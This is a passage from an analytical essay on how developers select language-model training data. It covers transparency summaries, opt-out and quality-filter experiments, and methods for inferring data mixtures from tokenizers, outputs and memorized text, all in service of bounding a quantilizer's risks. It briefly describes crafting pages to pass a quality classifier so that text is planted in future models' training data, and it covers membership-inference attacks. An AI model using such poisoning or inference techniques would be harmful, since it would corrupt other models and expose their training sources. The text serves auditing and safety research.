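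Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers training data in one paragraph. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data, which it cleaned with methods "including deduplication and classification". Classifiers can sort text by language, quality, subject or danger, but Anthropic doesn't specify in that paragraph which of these criteria it used.

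The rest of the card provides some indirect evidence of what the models know about dangerous subjects. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. If Fable refuses a question about a pathogen, that doesn't show that Anthropic removed text about pathogens from the training data. Anthropic judges that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Whatever Anthropic filtered out, it did not leave the model ignorant of the subject in the way that *Deep Ignorance* describes. Anyone quantilizing over a base model with this much knowledge would have to assume that it could produce harmful plans.

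### Models with published weights

Open-weight developers' disclosures matter more to a quantilizer's operator than those of closed services, but the best-known ones aren't much better. Google uses the same sentences about its crawlers in its summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model, as it does for the closed Gemini models.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. Gemma 4 gets a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gets a D+ for both. The lab couldn't find a summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

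The best grades go mostly to smaller European projects. The French company Pleias gets an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+. Kieran Maynard, who compared the filed summaries, notes that Apertus's developers report using public datasets and no crawler of their own. Outsiders can therefore obtain the text the developers started from, which they can't do with a private crawl. An operator who wants to audit the base has a reason to choose such a model even if it is less capable.

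### Grades for transparency

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reported 39 in early August, when enforcement began. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, and it listed another 46 models that it believed needed one.

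The first version of Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated July 2026, though the model had been on the EU market since November 2025. Companies seem to have filed because of the threat of fines, but their summaries don't yet give much detail. None of the summaries the lab had found by August named the specific websites the developer crawled.

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on 242 points, which cover how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and how easy it is to find and understand. Forty-six of the points concern crawled data and 17 concern data processing. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's gets a C. Both get a D+ for usefulness. The grades mainly reflect how well a developer filled in the Commission's form. The form has no field for mixture weights, so even an A+ doesn't guarantee that anyone could calculate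 L.

Some answers are hard to interpret even where the form is clear. OpenAI ticked "No" for training on users' interactions with the AI model and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products, but gave ChatGPT as an example of those products. Maynard found that Google answered only three of the six yes-or-no questions about sources, so a blank there doesn't mean "No", though it could easily be counted as one in an automated comparison of many summaries.

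Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers a point for each question they answer adequately. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google earned a point for naming its crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. It earned none for its answer to a question about the five largest sources of user data in its training, by volume. That question is closer to what an operator needs than the EU form, which requires only a general description of the products that supplied user data. Google opened its answer with a phrase about a "large-scale" pretraining dataset and reused the phrase in its EU summary.

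Points of this kind measure disclosure, and a developer can earn them without revealing how much of its data comes from each source. A company that names its crawler earns the point whether crawled text makes up 1% of its corpus or 90%. An operator would learn more from the individual answers than from a total score.

Developers also reuse the same wording from one model to the next. OpenAI described the smaller public datasets behind GPT-5.2 in the same words it later used for GPT-6 Astra. The system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, already called the training data a "proprietary mix". The developers may have changed their filters several times between models without changing the description. However, the AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic's and Mistral's separate summaries for related models often show important differences, whereas Google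 covers a whole family in one document.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets behind generative AI systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes policymakers' hope that such disclosures will work like nutrition labels. Nutrition labels give amounts, however. A list of data sources without proportions could describe very different datasets, just as a label listing sugar, salt and fat without quantities could describe very different foods.

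### One summary, two different bases

Two developers can file nearly the same EU summary for very different bases. Suppose each starts with 40 trillion tokens of text that matches the reference distribution, with 1% from a licensed newspaper archive and the rest from Common Crawl. Their filters remove text evenly within each source.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl text kept | Half, or 19.8 trillion tokens | A third, or 13.2 trillion tokens |
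| Licensed archive | Half, used once: 0.2 trillion tokens | All of it, used ten times: 4 trillion tokens |
| Total | 20 trillion tokens | 17.2 trillion tokens |
| Archive's share | 1% | 23% |
| L, comparing the two sources | 1 | 23 |

Developers A and B both tick "more than 10 trillion tokens", name Common Crawl, confirm that they have a licence and report filtering for quality. If a harmful plan occurs only in the archive, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make the plan 10 times as likely as it is in the reference if it uses A's base, and about 230 times as likely if it uses B's.

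To tell the two apart, an operator needs three numbers for each source: the amount collected, the fraction kept and the number of repetitions. To calculate the weight for a narrower subject, such as tax advice, they need the same numbers for that subject. A developer is unlikely to have published them for every subject an operator might ask about, so access to the filter would be better. Anyone with the original text, the filter's code and cut-off, and the repetition counts could run relevant documents through the process and see which survive. Fully open corpora allow this, and researchers have used them to measure how much particular filters change a model.

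A developer could disclose much less than that and still help. If B published only that licensed text made up 23% of its training tokens, an operator would know to look into the archive. Publishing the retention rate for each broad category of website would also show whether the filter heavily favours some categories. Neither figure would establish a bound for rare outputs, but either could show that the corpus does not resemble the web.

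### Reasons for keeping the recipe secret

Competition is the most obvious reason developers withhold details of their training data. In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), the European think tank Open Future points out that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not that of GPT-4. Open Future attributes the change among leading companies to their search for an advantage over competitors. A company may spend a great deal on experiments to find a good data mixture, which a rival could copy from a single published table.

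In a policy paper on the EU template, Open Future (2024) argues that trade secrets should not be "a blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. It accepts that privacy, data protection and copyright prevent developers from sharing all their training data, but argues that the same concerns make transparency about the data necessary. After the Commission published its template, Open Future criticized it in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on the data's size, composition and origin.

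Competition is a good reason to withhold exact mixture weights and the code of a quality classifier. It is a weaker reason to withhold a list of crawled domains, because a rival can already crawl the public web and gains little from the names alone. It also doesn't explain why a developer wouldn't disclose which years its Common Crawl data comes from.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of those omissions. A newspaper that found its domain on a developer's list would have evidence for a copyright claim. The AI Accountability Lab noted in August that no summary mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training, such as Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. That fear is a poor argument for letting developers remain vague, because the AI Act requires summaries partly so that rightsholders can enforce their rights.

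The Commission requires little disclosure about licensed text because the rightsholders, as parties to the agreements, already know what they licensed. This makes sense if the only purpose is to protect rightsholders, but an operator is not a party to the agreements and may not know what text they cover.

Security is another argument for keeping filters secret. Someone who knew a quality classifier and its cut-off could write thousands of pages designed to pass it, and so plant text in the training data of future models. Publishing a list of the biology documents that a safety filter removed would be worse, because it would direct people to the most dangerous ones. These are good reasons to withhold a working filter and its list of removed documents, but they don't apply to overall figures. A developer could report, for example, that its safety filter removed 3% of biology text and 0.1% of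 everything else without helping anyone to evade it.

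## What training experiments and open corpora show about the size of the effect

Outsiders can't see how a commercial developer selected its text, but researchers can select text themselves, train models on it and measure what changes. In the main experiment of this kind, removing sites that opt out of AI crawling barely changed a small model's average test scores. Quality filters discard far more text than opt-outs do and change the scores more. Few of these experiments measured how often a model produces rare, harmful outputs, which is what a quantilizer's operator needs to know.

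### Two models that differ only in opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the "data compliance gap" as the difference in test performance between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on that corpus without the sites that opt out.

They began with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Using robots.txt files from January 2025, they removed documents from sites that disallowed a list of 11 crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, even if Common Crawl had collected the pages years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens, so L is about 1.09. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose. The mix of topics and formats otherwise hardly changed.

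Removing a site didn't remove all of its text. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a page from The New York Times. In the compliant corpus, 0.267% still did, often because another site had republished the article. A selection weight of zero for the Times, chosen because it blocks crawlers, would therefore be far too low.

Fan and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 billion tokens from each corpus. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the compliant corpus averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained without text from 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens, averaged 42.6%.

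The compliant model's tiny advantage comes from one test, WinoGrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, the full-corpus model averages 41.4% and the compliant model 41.1%. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. It's hard to see why losing news and science text would help with that, so the difference is probably chance. If chance can produce a difference that large, a real loss of a point or two on another test would be easy to miss.

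The models had also learned too few of the tested facts for removing a source to lower their scores much. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

The compliant model did worse on two kinds of factual question. One drew on tables and lists, which are common in scientific and medical documents. The other contained false claims that people wrote to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist these claims. The second loss is more worrying for a quantilizer, because a base that is easier to mislead may give more probability to plans that depend on a false claim.

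### Adding medical sites late in training

In the second part of the study, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 90 billion or 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion or 100 billion. Some runs used only compliant text in this last phase, while others also included documents from opted-out news, medical, or mathematics and science sites. This takes less compute than training every model from scratch, but it only approximates the gap because the opted-out text is added late in training.

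Only the medical sites, which included WebMD, Healthline and the journal publisher BioMed Central, had a consistent effect. In the longer training run, adding them raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on claims about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run, the first score fell by 0.4 points and the second rose by 0.6. This is modest evidence that opt-outs harm biomedical knowledge. The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites, so the other two groups may have been too small to show an effect.

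Those medical sites make up less than 1% of the corpus, yet removing them has a measurable effect in their own field. This fits the earlier argument that L for a particular prompt can be much larger than L for the corpus. An operator could check this for their own prompts using the project's website, also called *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. It provides labels showing whether each document in the FineWeb corpora comes from a site that opts out, and a list of more than 487,000 English domains that restrict AI crawlers. For tax advice, for example, the operator could collect the documents on that subject and count how many the opt-outs would remove.

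### Models built only on permitted text

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied the same kind of opt-out at a much larger scale. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to two million domains and applied them to crawls going back to 2013, removing whatever the files blocked. They kept text from sites that were offline or whose file was unavailable, which meant treating closed newspapers, for example, as consenting.

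The opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest, which gives an L of 1.09 for English and 1.04 for the other languages. On tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3%. On factual knowledge, Apertus averaged 58.9% and Llama 66.7%. However, nobody trained a second Apertus on the text that the project removed, and about 40% of Apertus's training text isn't in English, so the opt-outs could explain some of the gap in factual knowledge or none of it.

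Apertus is more useful to study. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, continued training both models on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens under the same opt-out policy, and added images and audio. They published the base models, the training datasets and the code that prepared them, and no closed developer offers anything comparable. Given enough time and computing power, an operator can work out how much was collected from each source, what fraction was kept and how many times it was repeated.

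A stricter approach is to train only on text whose owners have explicitly allowed reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed or public domain text, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and old books. They also avoided text generated by language models, which removes one way L can become infinite.

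Kandpal and colleagues tested the Common Pile by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile beat the one trained on FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. It did significantly worse on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues, and on PIQA, which asks how to do ordinary physical tasks. They point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. The pattern held for models with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

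This weakness matters more to a quantilizer's operator than the respectable average does, because a corpus of patents, court decisions and books from before 1929 is a poor sample of what ordinary people do. Honouring opt-outs raised the share of personal blogs in FineWeb-Edu, but requiring an open licence removes nearly all of them, so a developer's statement that it "respects rightsholders" doesn't show how the mix changed.

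### Filters that keep about a tenth of the text

Opt-outs are a small part of the selection in these corpora. Both of Fan and colleagues' models started from FineWeb-Edu, which had already gone through a much more severe filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes that filter in detail.

The FineWeb-Edu team used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They instructed it to add points as a page met more criteria and to focus on material for schoolchildren, because it otherwise tended to favor highly technical pages. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they used most of the ratings to train a far smaller classifier to predict the score. They then ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens and kept the documents that scored at least 3.

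*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM-Baseline, a corpus filtered with a simpler classifier called fastText, which judges a document by its words. The developers trained the classifier on about 400,000 examples. Half were good examples, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the rest were random web pages. The classifier scores each new document by how closely it resembles the good examples, and the developers kept the top 10%.

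The table compares these filters with the opt-outs. Each L is 1/α, as in the earlier formula, and is relative to the text just before that step. *GneissWeb* (2025) gives the figure for the looser FineWeb-Edu filter.

| Selection step | Share kept | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-outs in Apertus, languages other than English | 96% of tokens | 1.04 |
| Opt-outs in Apertus, English | 92% of tokens | 1.09 |
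| FineWeb-Edu, minimum score 2 | 36% of tokens | 2.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 10% of documents | 10 |
| FineWeb-Edu, minimum score 3 | 8.7% of tokens | 11.5 |

Moving the FineWeb-Edu cut-off by one point changes L by a factor of four. If a closed developer discloses only that it filters for quality, its L could be anywhere in this range or outside it. Apertus used both versions of FineWeb-Edu at different stages of training, so the quality filters changed its mix far more than the opt-outs did, even though the project was designed around consent.

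The filters also affect test scores. Models with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33% on MMLU after training on FineWeb and 37% after training on FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, the score rose from 46% to 57%. Developers choose their cut-offs largely based on results like these. *DataComp-LM* kept the top 10% of documents because doing so gave a better average score than keeping 15% or 20%. Nobody checked whether the stricter cut-off also made harmful advice more common.

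### Whose writing passes

A retention rate gives the largest possible increase for any document but doesn't show which documents benefit. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better than one trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts, 4chan posts and tweets in African American English.

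In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied the last of these differences across 12 open corpora, most of them in English. African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents, far below its speakers' share of the US population. Most of the automated language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep text in what they call White Mainstream English. If a filter keeps 10% of mainstream text and 5% of African American text on the same subject, the ratio of African American to mainstream text is halved, although the corpus may still contain as many documents on the subject as its developer intended. A base model trained on that corpus imitates some people more faithfully than others, so it's a worse approximation of a reference distribution meant to cover everyone.

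Quality filters can also favor different kinds of text. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to find out whose pages different filters keep. It reports that filters favor particular subjects, such as news and media, because of the examples chosen to represent "high quality" text. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a DCLM-style classifier may have learned to score text formatted like a news article as low quality, because its positive examples are mainly questions and answers. A filter that favors news could partly make up for the news that opt-outs remove, while one that scores it low would remove still more. An operator who reads "quality filtering" in a developer's summary can't tell which of these happened.

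A document's style can affect whether a filter keeps it as much as its content does. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7% of the documents went from failing the filter to passing it. That's a large change for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of the text. It also gives an operator a reason to worry about confident bad advice, because the filter may keep a dangerous investment scheme that reads like an encyclopedia entry and discard a warning about it that reads like a forum complaint.

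### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tested a filter designed to remove harmful text, which quality filters affect only by accident. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, and the researchers found no decline in unrelated abilities.

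The missing knowledge was also hard to restore through further training, which anyone with an open model's weights can try. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and did far better than models given safeguards only after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Giving a quantilizer access to search can therefore remove much of the protection.

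This is the best experimental evidence that selection can make a quantilizer's base safer, and it fits the negative covariance between weight and cost discussed earlier. But the case was fairly easy, because the researchers knew which subject they were worried about, and harmful plans in that subject need specialist knowledge that few documents contain. Developers can't write a filter for harms that nobody has thought of. Many harms also need no special knowledge, such as a model suggesting that a company hide a debt or ignore a safety complaint.

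### How equal scores can hide unequal risks

Most of these studies judge a corpus by multiple-choice tests. In the usual method, which Apertus's developers also used for their base models, the model gets the point if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other choice. The probabilities of the wrong answers don't affect the score as long as they stay lower.

A quantilizer can amplify those probabilities. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two models answer a question about how to pay less tax, and the operator's utility function measures only the money saved, so it ranks an illegal scheme first.

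| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a legal deduction (the correct answer) | 90% | 70% |
| Probability of an illegal scheme | 1% | 20% |
| Probability of two useless answers together | 9% | 10% |
| Test result | Correct | Correct |
| Chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the illegal scheme | 10% | 100% |

The test gives both models the same score, but after the quantilizer's amplification one is ten times as dangerous as the other. A model's score may also fall while the risk stays the same, if probability moves from one harmless answer to another.

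Averaging over many questions also hides large losses on individual subjects. If a model gets 30 points worse on a subject that makes up 1% of a test, its average falls by only 0.3 points. That equals the difference between Fan and colleagues' two main models, which could reasonably be called close to zero. Opt-outs cluster by subject and publisher, so they are likely to cause concentrated losses of this kind.

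The one direct measurement of how far a filter can raise the share of a rare kind of text comes from an experiment in *Gaperon* (2025), which hid test questions in a large web corpus and ranked all the text with several quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a test question had leaked onto the web and a developer kept only that top 5%, the question would appear about 20 times as often in training, which is the full factor of 1/α that the formula allows. The bound for a strict filter can therefore be an accurate estimate, rather than a pessimistic limit, for the kind of text that the filter ranks highest.

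*DataComp-LM* removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag from its filtered corpus and trained again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so leaked questions probably don't explain the corpus's high scores on those two tests.

### Opinions and values

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training corpora and those in models' outputs on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. So if opt-outs or filters shift the stances in a corpus, the model's outputs may well shift too. But the study also suggests that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on the overall politics of a corpus. That is some reassurance about average opinion, though not about extreme texts. The correlation also doesn't show how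 much a model's outputs would change if a developer removed a particular group of websites.

*Alignment Pretraining* changed the training data and then measured behaviour. When the researchers added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, also filtering out ordinary discussion of AI usually reduced misaligned behaviour only slightly further. When they added the documents in an extra phase at the end of pretraining, filtering brought no benefit. Filtering also made little difference to scores on personality tests, including one for manipulative and callous traits. One experiment on one subject can't establish that adding text generally affects models more than removing it, but if it does, heavily repeated licensed text and synthetic text should concern operators more than opt-outs.

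Neither of these studies isolates the effect of opt-outs. Fan and colleagues did isolate it, but they tested the models' knowledge and how much they copied, not their values or whether they gave harmful advice. Their design would suit a study of quantilizers well if it measured harm instead. A researcher could give the full and compliant models the same prompts, draw thousands of plans from each, rank both sets with the same utility function and compare how much harm the top 1% of each set would do. Models of this size write poor plans, so the comparison would be worth repeating with larger ones.

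### From small English models to commercial ones

The effect of a filter can change with the amount of computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied training with plenty of computing power and a limited supply of text. Low-quality text made models worse when they had little training, but large models with enough training did best with no filter and even benefited from pages that a filter would have removed. The advantage of FineWeb-Edu in small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to what a large developer does now. A developer that acted on the paper's findings would bring the L from its quality filter back towards 1. But OpenAI and Google both list quality filters in their 2026 summaries, so they haven't dropped them entirely.

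The effect of opt-outs might also grow with model size. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorize more readily, so they could lose more knowledge when a source disappears. They tested for this with 1,000 factual questions about New York Times articles. Their full model answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%. A difference that small could be chance. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model trained on much more text, scored 36.4%, so a comparison at that size could have shown a larger gap. But a larger model may also learn the same facts from more of the copies and summaries that remain on other sites.

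Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Opt-outs removed a smaller share of Apertus's text in other languages than in English, but that figure combines hundreds of languages. In a language with only two or three large news sites, one site's opt-out could remove most of the recent reporting while barely changing the multilingual total.

Commercial developers also start with different material. The open corpora come mostly from Common Crawl, with some code, books and encyclopedias added. A closed developer may have its own crawl, licensed archives, scanned books and synthetic text, each of which could fill a gap that the open experiments found or create a new one. If a developer licensed the journals and health sites that Fan and colleagues removed, its model might have no biomedical gap or might rely too heavily on those publishers. The opt-outs in these experiments date from January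 2025, before several large publishers began to block crawlers by default.

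## What can be inferred from the finished model

A commercial developer's finished model contains some evidence of what that particular developer kept, which experiments on open corpora can't provide. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the tokenizer, the text the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to other people's text, and its weights. Studying the weights requires the most access and studying the tokenizer the least, because even developers of closed models often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate their bills.

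### The order of a tokenizer's merges

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which learns a vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's list, a semicolon followed by a new line is the 52nd merge, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

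In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) show how to use this record to estimate the proportion of each category of text, such as English or code, in the mixture. They take sample text for each category, apply the merges in order and count the pairs at every step. The pair the tokenizer merged next must have been the most frequent in the real mixture, which rules out any mixture where another pair would have been more frequent.

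Suppose a share *a* of the text is English and the rest is code. The next merge is a pair that occurs 30 times per page in English and 10 times in code. It beat a pair that occurs 10 times per page in English and 50 times in code. So

30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 50(1 − a)

and at least two-thirds of the text is English. A later merge might imply that English makes up at most 70%, and thousands of merges together can leave a very narrow range. The sample text never matches the real training text exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. The method chooses the proportions that violate them least.

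On tokenizers that Hayase and colleagues trained themselves, the typical error was far below a tenth of a percentage point for a mixture of ten languages. For five domains (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code) it was about 1.3 points, because English text from different sources shares most of its vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the samples were a poor match for the training data, with the tokenizer trained on web pages and the samples taken from Wikipedia.

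The method gives 63% code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's, and 58% code and 17% books for the tokenizer of the first two Claude generations.

But these are estimates of the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while the estimate from the tokenizer's merges is 23%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate sample with more books. Some developers reuse all or part of an existing tokenizer. Llama 3's begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, and the DCLM models use one that another project trained on an older corpus, the Pile. The DCLM models' merge list therefore contains no information about the filter that kept a tenth of the documents for DCLM-Baseline.

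A tokenizer can also give evidence about individual websites, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) first demonstrated. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains that this evidence comes from rare strings. The name of a small town's football club, for example, may become a token only because one site used it hundreds of times, whereas common strings become tokens whether or not that site is in the sample. To test whether a site was included, researchers compare the target tokenizer with others they trained with and without the site.

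The researchers tried this on 4,133 websites from C4. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test found 37% of the sites in the tokenizer's training text and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Opt-outs usually cover whole sites, so an auditor would want a test of whole sites. But the researchers knew how the target tokenizer was trained and could sample from the same pool of websites. Someone testing a commercial tokenizer would have to guess both. The 2025 paper found distinctive tokens in tokenizers from OpenAI and DeepSeek, but without a published list of sources nobody can check how often such tokens point to the right site.

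### Estimating proportions from what a model writes

A user who can sample from a base model can also directly study the text it generates. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, first tested whether public web corpora can be told apart. A small classifier assigned single passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb to the right corpus 75% of the time, where guessing gives 33%, even though all three corpora come from Common Crawl and went through similar cleaning. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time.

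They then generated text from three base models, each trained on a different corpus, giving each model only a single token to start from. The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, assigned 89% of these passages to the corpus the model was trained on, almost the same as its score on the original text. A model trained on a mixture should generate passages in roughly the proportions of that mixture, so counting the classifier's labels gives an estimate of those proportions. On two models with known mixtures, the estimates were close for most sources, although the classifier mislabeled some Common Crawl text as C4.

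The counts are directly useful to a quantilizer's operator because the model's output is the base distribution. If 20% of the samples read like forum posts, the quantilizer starts from that share, whatever the developer trained on. However, these samples follow a nearly empty prompt, and the proportions could be completely different after a prompt about tax advice.

The classifier also relies partly on formatting. The software that extracted the text of DCLM-Baseline often put blank lines between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel removed formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. A match with a public corpus may therefore reflect a developer's extraction software more than its choice of pages.

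*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) corrects the counts for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of web text and 80% of book text as books. If it labels 24% of a model's output as books, the true share *b* satisfies 0.1(1 − b) + 0.8b = 0.24, so b is 20%. With more categories, the method solves the same kind of equation for all of them at once.

Each estimate is scored by its overlap with the true mixture. The overlap was 95% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. It was 86% for a newer model, OLMo-3, which was tested after every setting had been fixed. The table shows the individual estimates.

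| Source | True share in OLMo-3 | Estimated share | Estimate divided by truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 76.88% | 75.37% | 0.98 |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% | 0.27 |
| GitHub | 7.06% | 12.38% | 1.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.60% | 0.40% | 0.15 |
| arXiv papers | 0.82% | 0.09% | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% | 208 |

The 86% overlap is lower than the 87.6% that someone would have scored by assuming OLMo-3 had the same mixture as the first OLMo model. Both consist mostly of web text, so a high overlap is easy to achieve. L depends on ratios, and an operator who used these estimates to calculate Wikipedia's selection weight would be wrong by a factor of about 200.

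The method also has trouble separating text from closely related sources. When Luo and colleagues estimated C4 and the rest of Common Crawl separately for Llama, the overlap fell from 95% to 42%. They attribute this to the similarity of the two sources, since C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl. A better classifier might help, because Mansour and Heckel separated the same two sources well in the original text, using far more training examples. For 87 programming languages, the overlap was only 30%.

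Even the wording of the prompts matters. Neutral prompts gave an overlap of 94% for OLMo-1B, but prompts asking for explanatory text gave 23%.

One experiment comes closer to measuring harm. Luo and colleagues trained small models on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens came from a collection of toxic prompts, and the method estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates ranked the three models correctly, so the method could help someone decide which of several models to examine first. But they were 2 to 3 percentage points too high. A plan that makes up one in 100,000 of a model's outputs can make a quantilizer dangerous, and a 2-point error is 2,000 times that share.

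The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, which combines the proportions in a model's output with formulas for how a mixture affects performance. It suggests that developers could use recovered mixtures as starting points for their own. If these methods become accurate, a developer that keeps its mixture secret for competitive reasons will have less to protect, but it will also have a reason to make its models harder to sample freely.

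### Sentences a model can repeat

A model's ability to reproduce a document is the most direct evidence that the document was in its training data. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce text from websites that refuse AI crawlers. They collected distinctive sentences that a Google search found almost nowhere else, gave a model the sentence before each one, and measured how closely its continuation matched the original.

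Of 1,796 sentences from before May 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o-mini 65. The open-weight models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 45 and 26. One match repeated a news site's formatting tag along with a sentence about two American football players.

The figures for the closed models are weaker evidence than they appear, because the prompts included the words of the sentence the model was supposed to recall. A capable model can sometimes put those words in the right order without having seen the sentence before. Cui and colleagues checked their method for open models on a model with known training data and found no false matches, but that check doesn't cover the prompts they used for closed models.

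A match also does not show that a crawler broke the rules. The sentences date from before sites could refuse OpenAI's and Google's AI crawlers by name, and they could have reached a developer through Common Crawl or a copy.

A model's failure to reproduce a text is hardly any evidence that the text was missing from its training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a small model on about seven million documents and picked out the 1,000 that a strong statistical test rated most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were, but even the easiest to recover would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor who searched for those documents in the model's output would have found nothing and might have concluded that the developer left them out.

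Larger models memorize more readily, so the result would be less extreme for a commercial model. This effect of size also makes counts hard to compare between models. Gemini's 112 matches and Llama's 26 could reflect differences in size, prompts, repetition or training data.
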